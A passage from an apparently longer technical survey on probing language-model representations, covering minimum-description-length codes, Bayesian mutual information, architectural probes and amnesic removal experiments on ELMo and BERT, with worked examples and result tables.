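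A mathematician with an unproved statement lacks only computation, but someone who wants to tag the words of a Basque sentence without knowing Basque needs labelled examples or a textbook. The sentence may well determine every tag, but no amount of thought will tell this person which words are verbs. Mutual information does not account for this need, just as it does not account for computation. Pimentel and Cotterell point out that if $d_N$ is a set of $N$ labelled examples drawn independently, then $H(T\mid d_N)=H(T)$, because mutual information assumes an observer who already knows the distribution that produced the examples and so learns nothing from them.

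### Sending the labels and the probe

Voita and Titov turn probing into a communication problem. Alice has the vectors $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and their labels $t_1,\dots,t_n$. Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both of them already had the same trained probe $q$, a standard code would need

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q(t_i\mid r_i)$$

bits, which is the probe's cross-entropy added up over all the labels. Without any probe, Alice could treat the $K$ possible labels as equally likely and send them in $n\log_2 K$ bits, the uniform code. Since Bob does not have her probe, she must also get it to him somehow, and the codelength includes that cost. This is the idea of minimum description length (MDL). A representation scores well only if some probe predicts the labels well and is itself cheap to communicate.

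The variational code sends the probe directly. Writing out every weight to the same precision would be wasteful, because an MLP can have millions of weights and many of them hardly matter. So Alice and Bob first agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights. Alice then learns a second distribution $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that need exact values and wide for the others. The codelength is

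$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q_\theta(t_i\mid r_i)\right].$$

The first term is the code length of the probe, and a weight whose distribution stays at the prior adds nothing to it. The second is the average code length of the labels when the weights $\theta$ are drawn from $\beta$. Training minimises the sum. The version that Voita and Titov use also removes units the probe does not need, so training, rather than the researcher, sets the probe's size.

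The online code never sends the probe. Alice and Bob agree on its architecture, its initial weights and the training procedure, and they divide the labels into blocks that end at positions $n_1<n_2<\dots<n_B=n$. Alice sends the first block with the uniform code. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the second block. They train again on everything sent so far, and continue in this way to the end. If $q_j$ is the probe trained on the first $n_j$ labels, the codelength is

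$$L_{\text{online}}=n_1\log_2 K-\sum_{j=1}^{B-1}\;\sum_{i=n_j+1}^{n_{j+1}}\log_2 q_j(t_i\mid r_i).$$

A probe that learns quickly from few examples makes the later blocks cheap.

### An online code by hand

Suppose there are eight words, four nouns and four verbs, and each block contains one word. The representation has the value A for every noun and B for every verb. The probe predicts tags from counts. If it has seen a value $k$ times, always with the same tag, it gives that tag probability $(k+1)/(k+2)$.

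The first A takes 1 bit, because the probe has no earlier A to learn from and gives each label a probability of 1/2. For the next three, the probe gives "noun" a probability of 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which takes 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32 bits. The four probabilities multiply to 1/5, so the nouns take $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits altogether. The verbs take the same number, so the codelength is 4.64 bits, compared with 8 for the uniform code.

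Now suppose the representation has four values, two for nouns and two for verbs, and each occurs twice. Encoding the two tags for each value takes $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits, for a total of 6.34. If every word has its own value, no value repeats and the codelength is the full 8 bits. The mutual information is 1 bit in all three cases because the value determines the tag, but the codelengths differ because the probe has different amounts to learn.

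| Representation | Codelength | Cost of eight new labels with the final probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values | 4.64 | 2.10 | 2.54 |
| Four values | 6.34 | 3.32 | 3.02 |
| A new number for every word | 8.00 | 8.00 | 0.00 |

The last column shows a recent use of the online code. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) start with the online code length and subtract the length the final model would need to encode the same number of new labels. They treat the remainder as the information that training stored in the model's weights. They want to find out whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or only brings out an ability it already had. They prove that the expected remainder is zero when the labels are random, however long the training lasts.

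The table shows that the remainder alone does not measure effort. It is zero for the numbered words, where the probe learned nothing, and larger for four values than for two. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) reports a similar pattern for RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text. Its estimate of the probe's share of the codelength was generally smallest for the network with random weights. A probe that learns little takes few bits to describe, so only the total codelength can rank representations.

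### Codelengths for ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that has very low selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table gives accuracy in per cent and codelength in kilobits (kbits), first for the real tags and then for the control task. The uniform code would take about 5,100 kbits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
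|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, whose vectors do not depend on context, the probe learned the control task's meaningless labels more accurately than the real ones. Yet the meaningless labels took 267 kbits to send, compared with 163 for the real ones. At layer 1, where the accuracies are less than six points apart, the meaningless labels took more than five times as many bits. The extra bits went to describing a larger probe. At layer 1, training pruned the probe for the real tags to 55 units in the first hidden layer and 35 in the second, but kept 272 and 260 in the probe for the control task.

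Some of this gap would appear with any representation. In the control task, Alice has to send the tag of every distinct word, because one word's tag doesn't help predict another's. Real tags follow patterns that cover many words. The comparison therefore shows that memorising increases codelength even when it doesn't lower accuracy, but the size of the gap depends partly on how many different words the text contains.

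Voita and Titov also tried ten probes with different sizes and numbers of layers. At the model's layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control task in eight of the ten settings, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. They conclude that with codelength there is no need to search for a good probe setting. Their figures support this for the ranking of the two tasks, but the codelengths themselves are less stable. At layer 1, the online code ranged only from 87 to 96 kbits for the real tags, but from 477 to 790 kbits for the control task.

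The codelength for real tags was also shorter on ELMo's first layer than on its second, whichever random seed the probe started from, whereas the ranking by accuracy changed with the seed. But the control task had a shorter codelength on the first layer too, at 470 kbits against 612, so the consistently shorter code for real tags could again come from easier word identification.

### Trained and random weights

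In a second experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy in which they replaced all the weights above layer 0 with random matrices. The copy kept ELMo's trained layer 0, so the comparison measures only what training added to the processing of context. They tested seven properties, including the type of a phrase, the role a phrase plays for its verb (semantic role), whether two phrases refer to the same thing (coreference), and the relation between two nouns. The table gives codelengths in kbits for layer 0 and for layer 1 of each network.

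| Property | Layer 0, variational | Random, variational | Trained, variational | Layer 0, online | Random, online | Trained, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 483 | 273 | 209 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrase type | 1,181 | 877 | 603 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependency label | 158 | 103 | 80 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Named entities | 40 | 34 | 27 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic role | 411 | 306 | 228 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
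| Coreference | 57.4 | 54.5 | 50.3 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relation between nouns | 11.5 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

The trained layer has the shorter code in every row. The one exception at layer 2 is the variational code for coreference, which is 54.3 kbits with random weights and 56.8 kbits with trained ones.

If both networks preserve the sentence, the difference between their codelengths comes entirely from how hard the labels are to learn. But moving from layer 0 to either contextual layer also mixes in the neighbouring words, even with random weights, and that alone shortens the code a great deal. For part of speech, the variational code falls by 210 kbits with random weights and by 274 kbits with trained ones.

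Voita and Titov write that context helps the random network at most half as much as the trained one, but their part-of-speech figures for the variational code do not support this. Relative to the uniform code, layer 0 shortens the message by a factor of 23.4, the random network by 41.4 and the trained one by 54.0, so the random network's gain over layer 0 is more than half the trained network's. The size of the random network's gain can also depend on the code. For phrase type, random weights achieve 53% of the trained network's saving with the variational code but only 12% with the online code.

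Accuracy did reflect training here, since the probe mistagged 2.2% of words with the trained layer and 4.3% with the random one. Codelength is more useful where accuracies are nearly equal, as they were for ELMo's two upper layers.

### Rankings that change with the amount of data

A codelength depends on the size of the dataset. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) plot a probe's loss against the number of labelled examples. Accuracy-style evaluation uses one point on this curve, mutual information corresponds to the loss that a sufficiently flexible probe reaches with unlimited data, and the online codelength is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset. The curves for two representations can cross, and their ranking then depends on how much data the researcher uses.

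Their theoretical example uses inputs of $d$ random bits. The label indicates whether the number of ones in some fixed but unknown subset of the bits is odd or even. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong with probability $\alpha$, and the other is the raw input. With $d=100$ and $\alpha=0.1$, encoding each label from the noisy copy takes about 0.47 bits, however many examples come before it. With the raw input, the first labels take 1 bit each, but every informative example rules out half of the remaining subsets. After 100 such examples only one subset is left, and further labels take no bits. The noisy copy gives the shorter code up to about 213 labels, after which the raw input does.

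Whitney and colleagues found the same reversal in ELMo. With 461 labelled words, layer 0 had the shortest part-of-speech code, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 words, layer 1's code was 43% shorter than layer 0's. They propose to fix a target loss $\varepsilon$ and measure the cost of reaching it. If $L(i)$ is the probe's expected loss after $i$ examples, the surplus description length is

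$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\bigl(0,\,L(i)-\varepsilon\bigr).$$

A simpler alternative is to count the examples needed to reach $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, layer 1 needed 237,967 words, layer 2 needed the whole set of 474,838, and layer 0 never reached the target. These measures still depend on $\varepsilon$ and on the probe, but no longer on the size of the dataset, provided it is large enough.

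The online code remains in use. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines it with control tasks to probe a time-series model. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) studies the features of speech sounds in several languages, and divides the uniform codelength by the online one to make datasets of different sizes comparable. This ratio still depends on dataset size. In the example with values A and B, it is $8/4.64=1.7$ for eight words and $80/(2\log_2 41)=7.5$ for eighty, although the representation and its relation to the tags are the same.

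Some evidence suggests that the quantity matters outside the probing experiment. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on a finding by Charles Lovering and colleagues that how easily a probe can extract a feature after pretraining, together with the evidence in the fine-tuning data, predicts how much the fine-tuned model relies on that feature. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of text-retrieval models, cites earlier work in which the extractability of gender predicted gender bias in two language tasks. Extractability's ability to predict what a model does after further training would be hard to explain if it were only a fact about the probe.

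### Bayesian mutual information

Tiago Pimentel, the first author of the objection, revised his framework a year later with Ryan Cotterell. Pimentel and Cotterell kept the view that a probe should measure information but changed the observer. Their observer is a Bayesian agent, which starts with a prior over the parameters $\theta$ of a probe and updates it on labelled data $d_N$. To predict a label, the agent averages over the parameters that the data leave plausible:

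$$p_\theta(t\mid r,d_N)=\int p(t\mid r,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid d_N)\,d\theta.$$

Its uncertainty is the average surprise when reality supplies the labels,

$$H_\theta(T\mid R,d_N)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p_\theta(t\mid r,d_N)\right],$$

with $\mathbb{E}$ taken over the true distribution. Bayesian mutual information is the reduction that the representation brings:

$$I_\theta(R\to T\mid d_N)=H_\theta(T\mid d_N)-H_\theta(T\mid R,d_N).$$

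Both terms are cross-entropies, so the value can be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell illustrate this with two independent variables and an agent that wrongly expects them to match. Suppose that nouns and verbs are equally common, that a vector is A or B with equal probability, and that the two have nothing to do with each other. Before seeing any data, the agent gives "noun" a probability of 2/3 after A and "verb" a probability of 2/3 after B. Without the vector, it gives each tag one half and has an uncertainty of 1 bit. With the vector, its cross-entropy is

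$$\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac32+\tfrac12\log_2 3\approx 1.085\text{ bits},$$

so the Bayesian mutual information is about −0.085 bits. True mutual information is zero. An agent that computed its uncertainty from its own beliefs would conclude that the vector had told it 0.082 bits. In the 2020 experiments, a negative gain could only be an estimation error. Here it means that this observer, with this much data, predicts worse with the vector than without it.

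The data-processing inequality also fails. In Pimentel and Cotterell's counterexample, $Y$ is a random count with true mean $m$, and a yes-or-no label becomes more likely to be yes as $Y$ rises above $m$. The agent knows all of this except $m$, so it has to average over the possible means when it predicts the label from $Y$. If it is given $Z=Y-m$ instead, it doesn't need to know $m$ and can predict as well as anyone could. Subtracting a constant is reversible, so $Y$ and $Z$ have the same mutual information with the label, but the agent predicts better from $Z$.

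As the data grow, the new measure approaches the old ones. If the prior allows for the true distribution, and some technical conditions hold, Bayesian mutual information converges to mutual information. If the true distribution lies outside the agent's probe family, it converges to V-information. Before that point, the shortfall is

$$I(T;R)-I_\theta(R\to T\mid d_N)=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(t\mid r)\,\|\,p_\theta(t\mid r,d_N)\bigr)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(t)\,\|\,p_\theta(t\mid d_N)\bigr).$$

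The revised framework counts the first term on the right, the estimation error from the 2020 framework, as part of the result. With unlimited data and a rich enough family, all injective representations still reach the same limit and differ only in how fast they approach it.

Pimentel and Cotterell therefore plotted learning curves. For English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, they trained linear probes and MLPs on 50 amounts of data, from a single example to the whole collection. They compared fastText, BERT-like models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT for English, multilingual BERT for the other languages) and a baseline that gives each word a fixed random vector. In English part-of-speech tagging, the random vectors were far less informative than fastText at first, but the gap slowly closed as the probes received more data. The theory predicts this, since both identify the word and nothing more.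 ALBERT made the most information available in English. In the other languages, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText.

For English dependency labels, the BERT-like models had negative information when labels were scarce, while fastText's was positive. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that a probe with a weak prior and high-dimensional vectors easily overfits a few examples. Their method may exaggerate the effect, because they used the single most probable parameter setting to approximate an average over plausible settings, and averaging tends to reduce overfitting.

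This measure and the online code describe the same learning process. If Alice sends one label at a time and uses the agent's predictions, the bits she saves by having the representation are, on average,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} I_\theta(R\to T\mid d_{n-1}).$$

Codelength sums the probe's prediction loss over the whole course of learning, whereas Bayesian mutual information measures how much the representation helps the probe predict the labels after a given amount of data. Pimentel and Cotterell prefer Bayesian mutual information because codelength grows without limit as data accumulate. They raise the same objection to surplus description length. The objection applies when the target loss is the true entropy and the probe's parameters are continuous, but surplus description length stays finite if the probe can reach the target $\varepsilon$.

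### Whether the processing function brings in outside information

A blog post by lydianottingham objects that the counterexample to the data-processing inequality requires subtracting the true mean, which the agent does not know. Information therefore "sneaks into the equation" through the choice of function. The same applies to BERT, whose weights were learned from far more text than the sentences in a probing experiment. On this view, the inequality still holds, because the proofs take the function as given, although it had to be learned.

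This point is right about the counterexample. An agent that received $Y$ and $Z$ together could subtract one from the other and get the mean from a single observation. But the point does not cover every case, because some gains come from computation alone. In the exclusive-or example, the gain came from multiplying two bits, which requires no facts about the data.

For trained networks, a fuller account can include the training data. Let $\Phi$ stand for the facts about a language that an observer does not yet know, such as which contexts make "love" a verb. Let $C$ be the text that the network was trained on and $W$ its weights. Training computes $W$ from $C$ and some random numbers unrelated to $\Phi$, so the data-processing inequality gives

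$$I(\Phi;W)\le I(\Phi;C).$$

The network cannot contain more about the language than its training text did. The inequality survives once the account includes everything that went in.

This protest restates the second reply more than it defeats it. Researchers probe a language model to find out what training put into the function, and according to the protest, training did put something there. If two networks preserve the same sentences equally well but the same probe needs fewer labels with one than with the other, the difference comes from the function. The protest does rule out treating a short code as extra information about any one sentence, because the network only reduces how much the probe must learn across many sentences. That reduction need not come from training, as the random ELMo shows, so a comparison with the raw sentence cannot establish what training contributed.

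Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, work through a case where the outside information is easy to see. Their data form two round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, one for each class. A classifier estimates the centre of each cloud from $N$ labelled points and assigns new points to the nearer centre. With unlimited labels it becomes the best possible classifier, and no processing can help that one. For any finite $N$, it does better after a projection to fewer dimensions that keeps the full distance between the centres. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the squared ratio of half that distance to the spread of the clouds, the error rate is approximately

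$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathcal{S}}}{\sqrt{1+\frac1N\left(\frac{d}{2\mathcal{S}}+1\right)+\frac{d}{4\mathcal{S}N^2}}}\right),$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. For $\mathcal{S}=4$ and ten labelled points per class, the error is about 30% in 1,000 dimensions and 10% after a projection to 100. The best possible classifier makes 2.3% errors in both.

Turgeman and Tirer prove that an algorithm can learn such a projection from unlabelled points. The projection adds outside information, the direction in which the two clouds differ, which the algorithm finds without class labels. Language models likewise learn from text without part-of-speech tags, so the projection is a simple example of what researchers hope to detect by probing. But the projection only discards noise, so a representation can greatly reduce the number of labels a probe needs without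 containing anything that should be called a grammatical category.

### Probing as a measure of inductive bias

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some solutions over others before the data decide between them. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, propose that probing should measure how well a representation's bias suits a task. They treat the representation $R$ and a probe specification $P$ as one model, where $P$ fixes an architecture and a prior over its weights. They then compute the probability that this model gives to all the observed labels together, known as the evidence:

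$$p(t_{1:n}\mid r_{1:n},P)=\int p(\theta\mid P)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(t_i\mid r_i,\theta)\,d\theta.$$

A probe gives the true labels a low probability if it is too simple to fit them or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many labellings that did not occur.

The evidence is the probability of all the labels, which is the product of the probability of each label given those before it. Its negative logarithm is therefore the length of the online code of a Bayesian agent that updates after every label. The counting probe in the worked example is such an agent, with a uniform prior. It gave each of the two groups of four labels a probability of 1/5, so its evidence is 1/25, and $-\log_2(1/25)$ is the 4.64 bits found before.

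Immer and colleagues' method differs from the others by letting each representation have its own best probe. They score a representation by its highest evidence over a set of linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers, each with adjustable weight decay. In 28 tasks, linear probes seldom had the highest evidence for properties of words or word pairs, which counts against choosing them by default. Even linear probes could overfit BERT's vectors when weight decay was too weak. FastText had a better inductive bias than multilingual BERT for verb tense, and for every word-level property in Turkish. BERT was better for dependency labels in all the languages, and for grammatical case in all but Turkish.

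No random representation beat a pretrained one. This result is weaker than it sounds because the random vectors here were either fresh noise for every token or a fixed vector for every word, and neither contains the context that an untrained network preserves.

### What the researcher still has to choose

All of these measures replace a fixed probe with an account of learning, so their results depend on the assumptions the learner starts with. In the worked example, the numbered words take 8 bits because the counting probe treats every number as unrelated to every other. If all the nouns happened to have odd numbers, a probe that counted odd and even numbers separately would need only 4.64 bits, the same as for A and B. With a prior tailored to the numbering, the labels could take almost no bits. How easy something is to learn therefore always depends on the learner's prior, which the researcher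 chooses. Pimentel and Cotterell used MLPs whose weights have a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10, and another prior would have given different curves.

Immer and colleagues choose the best probe for each representation, but the researcher must still decide which probes are candidates. If every specification were allowed, then by Theorem 1 the candidates would include, for every injective network, one that recovers the sentence and then applies the correct tagger, with all its prior probability on the right weights. Every such network would get the same maximal evidence, and the comparison would end in a tie, as the original objection predicted. The method can distinguish networks only because the researcher excluded those specifications.

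The code length also depends on the training procedure. Donoway and colleagues note that a higher learning rate may lead to a better final model but worse early predictions, which lengthen the code. They regard this dependence as "not a defect but a feature", because procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information. This is a fair defence of the code length as a description of a network and a learner together, but a claim about the network alone would have to hold for a range of learners.

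Kolmogorov complexity measures an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes that length by at most a constant that is the same for every object, so with enough data the choice of language stops mattering. This offers limited reassurance about probes, because the theorem does not cover probe families, which are far less general than programming languages. Even where the theorem applies, the constant can be large, and it need not be smaller than the 64 kbits that separate trained from random ELMo on part of speech.

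## Third reply: what matters is the information the model can use or does use

The first two replies leave the researcher to choose a probe family or a prior, while the third bases these choices on the network itself. On this view, probing should help explain what a model does, so information in a vector matters only if the rest of the model can use it. The weaker form of the reply limits the probe to functions that some part of the network could compute. The stronger form requires evidence that the model's output depends on the information.

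### A probe built like an attention head

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, argue that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that receives the vectors. Only the weights differ, because the researcher trains the probe to predict the property. If a network's last step is a matrix multiplication followed by a softmax, then under this principle the probe for the vectors that enter this step should be linear. Vectors elsewhere in the network may require a different probe.

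They applied the principle to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that combine information from several words. Each head has two learned matrices, $K$ and $Q$, and uses them to compute a weight for every pair of words:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left((Kr_i)^\top Qr_j\right)}{\sum_{j'}\exp\left((Kr_i)^\top Qr_{j'}\right)}.$$

The attentional probe computes the same weights, but starts with random matrices and trains them on sentences with annotated parse trees. It treats $w_{ij}$ as the strength of the link between words $i$ and $j$. The probability of a tree $a$ is the product of the weights of its links, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees:

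$$q(a\mid r)=\frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in a}w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'}\prod_{(i,j)\in a'}w_{ij}}.$$

Suppose that in "dogs bark", "dogs" gives a weight of 0.8 to "bark" and 0.2 to the root, a marker for the top of the tree. "Bark" gives 0.9 to the root and 0.1 to "dogs". The correct tree has "bark" at the top, and its weights multiply to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The only other tree has "dogs" at the top, and its weights multiply to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The probe therefore gives the correct tree a probability of 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or about 0.97.

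Pimentel and colleagues trained the probe on Basque, English, Tamil and Turkish text. They estimated that an English sentence contains an average of 31.2 bits of information about its tree. They got this estimate from a deep network and relied on the 2020 theorem to use it for every model. The table shows how much information the attentional probe extracted from each model's best layer.

| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
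|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (multilingual) | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |

The probe extracted far less from an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture. The probe also did better than a restricted version with $K=Q$, which resembles Hewitt and Manning's structural probe and extracted at most 23 bits from the English vectors. Earlier structural probes may therefore have underestimated how much syntax an attention head could read. But extracting 90% still leaves a shortfall of 3.2 bits, which makes the correct tree about nine times less probable.

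Pimentel and colleagues then replaced the probe's weights with those that BERT's own heads compute. No head's weights closely resembled a parse tree. Several heads might each use part of the tree, so this does not show that BERT ignores syntax. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the models could use most of the syntactic information, but leave open whether the models do use it.

The probe is an attention head with its own weights, trained on trees that linguists annotated. The heads in the finished model have fixed weights and may be unable to extract what the probe extracts, so the result describes what a head of this design could learn to extract from the vectors. The probe also compares all possible trees, which no attention head does. And a single head can compute much less than the layers above it can together, so a probe that copied all of these layers would be much less restricted.

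### Properties that the task does not need

A model can also contain information that does not help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes would detect such information. They trained networks to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network tell the three answers apart. They also made a version with only singular subjects and one with only singular direct objects.

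For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large random samples of the original data, where the property did vary. They then trained an MLP probe with 200 hidden units to predict the property in new sentences, and kept the relevant words in the probe's test data out of its training data. The networks were older designs. One added up the vectors of a sentence's words, and the others read the sentence in both directions, as ELMo does. In each cell of the table, the first number is the probe's accuracy in per cent when the property varied in the network's training data, and the second is its accuracy when the property was constant there. Guessing gives 50%.

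| Network | Initial word vectors | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | Pretrained | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| Two-directional, average | Pretrained | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| Two-directional, last state | Pretrained | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |
| Sum of word vectors | Random | 61.3 / 61.4 | 67.3 / 67.0 | 63.6 / 63.8 |
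| Two-directional, average | Random | 63.8 / 63.1 | 68.5 / 69.1 | 63.9 / 63.8 |
| Two-directional, last state | Random | 63.9 / 62.9 | 69.1 / 68.8 | 63.9 / 62.0 |

The probe's accuracy hardly depended on whether the property could help with the task. It depended much more on the word vectors the networks started with. When those vectors were pretrained, much of what the probe found had probably come from pretraining. But even in networks that started with random vectors, the probe could predict the property to some extent when it was useless for the task.

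In a simpler test, Ravichander and colleagues used networks trained to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. The probe did worse on networks with fewer hidden units, which suggests that smaller networks discard more irrelevant information.

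If these networks are injective, we should expect them to retain information that is useless for the task. The more important finding is that the same probe extracted it equally well, which is a problem for anyone who takes ease of extraction as a sign of what a task requires. We cannot tell from the probe's accuracy whether the networks trained on ordinary data used tense, though the experiment does not show that they ignored it.

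### Erasing what the probe reads

A researcher can test whether a model uses a property by removing the property from the vectors and seeing what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020).

They begin by training a linear probe, which finds a direction $\theta$ in the space of vectors that helps predict the property. They then subtract from every vector the part that lies along this direction:

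$$r'=r-\frac{\theta^\top r}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta.$$

For example, if $r=(2,1)$ and $\theta=(1,1)$, then $r'=(2,1)-1.5\,(1,1)=(0.5,-0.5)$. After this step, the entries of every vector add up to zero, so the probe can no longer distinguish the vectors. With more than two labels, the probe finds several directions at once. A new probe may still find the property along other directions, so they repeat the procedure until a linear probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then pass the altered vectors to the rest of BERT and measure how often it still predicts the correct word.

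Removing many directions could harm the model regardless of what information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, whose vectors have 768 entries. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After removing the property |
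|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The probe could detect the start and end of phrases, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score does not mean the model uses the property. They found almost no correlation (0.085) between probe accuracy for a property and the effect of removing it, but they tested only six properties, too few to show much about the general relation.

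The evidence is strongest for the 12 part-of-speech tags, because removing them lowered word accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by under 5. The evidence is much weaker for dependency labels, because removing random directions alone caused most of the drop. A second control gave each altered vector its correct label back and retrained the output layer. This restored word accuracy for every property except dependency labels, where it reached only 74%.

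In this experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it mainly had to repeat it. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Random removal lowered it by less than half a point. So phrase boundaries may matter a little when BERT has to work out the word from its context. They also mattered more in the middle layers than in the last one.

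Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's predictions much more for some types of word than for others. Its accuracy at predicting a hidden word fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In some sentences it now predicted "rotate" in place of "and", or "final" in place of "a". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after. A general loss of quality would not obviously produce this pattern.

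Removal and probing also gave different results across BERT's layers. When the word was visible, a probe could predict the 12 tags with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing this information did the most harm at layer 11, where BERT's performance fell by 41 points. Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech in the earlier layers, based on where a probe could extract them, though they had studied a larger version of BERT.

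### Grammatical number in BERT

Predicting words in general may not require a given property, so in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that does. They gave BERT Wikipedia sentences with the verb hidden, similar to "the boy that holds the keys [blank] to the movies", and checked whether it gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". To do this reliably, a model needs the information that the subject is singular.

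They removed grammatical number as Elazar and colleagues did, either from the subject's vector or from the vector at the hidden verb. The table shows the resulting drop in BERT's accuracy in percentage points, along with the effect of removing random directions for comparison.

| Layer | Subject | Subject, random | Hidden verb | Hidden verb, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
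| 6 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 1 |

BERT needs the subject's grammatical number at the subject in the early layers and at the verb in the late ones, so it must move that information between the two words in the layers between. Probing alone would not reveal this, because a linear probe could read a noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, including the last four, where removing that information had no effect.

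Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes the number of nouns and verbs along different directions. Removing the verb directions at the subject did no harm, nor did removing the noun directions at the hidden verb. A single linear probe trained on both could predict the number of either, but removing its directions had little effect at the hidden verb. Even a nearly perfect probe can therefore rely on directions that the model doesn't use.

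In a further experiment, they blocked attention between words. Stopping the hidden verb from attending directly to the subject lowered performance by about 10 points, while stopping every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40. Much of the information about number therefore reaches the verb through other words.

The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls these results strong evidence that BERT relies on the erased encodings. The agreement between the layers, the positions and the random controls supports this. But the zeros in the table are harder to interpret. At layer 8, removing number from either position alone causes a drop of at most 4 points, although BERT must still have the information somewhere. If several vectors contain it, or later layers can restore it, a removal experiment will not show that the model uses it.

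### Why removal is difficult to interpret

The procedure removes only what linear probes can find. In the earlier exclusive-or example, the best linear probe ignores both bits, so there would be no direction to remove. Elazar and colleagues found evidence of something similar in BERT. After they removed a property from one layer, linear probes could sometimes predict it well from later layers.

The procedure removes V-information for linear probes, but probably no mutual information. Two vectors become identical only if they differ solely along the removed directions, which is unlikely for real sentences. If the altered vectors still identify the sentence, then by Theorem 1 they carry as much information about the property as before. A removal experiment therefore tests whether the model depends on information in a form that a linear probe can extract.

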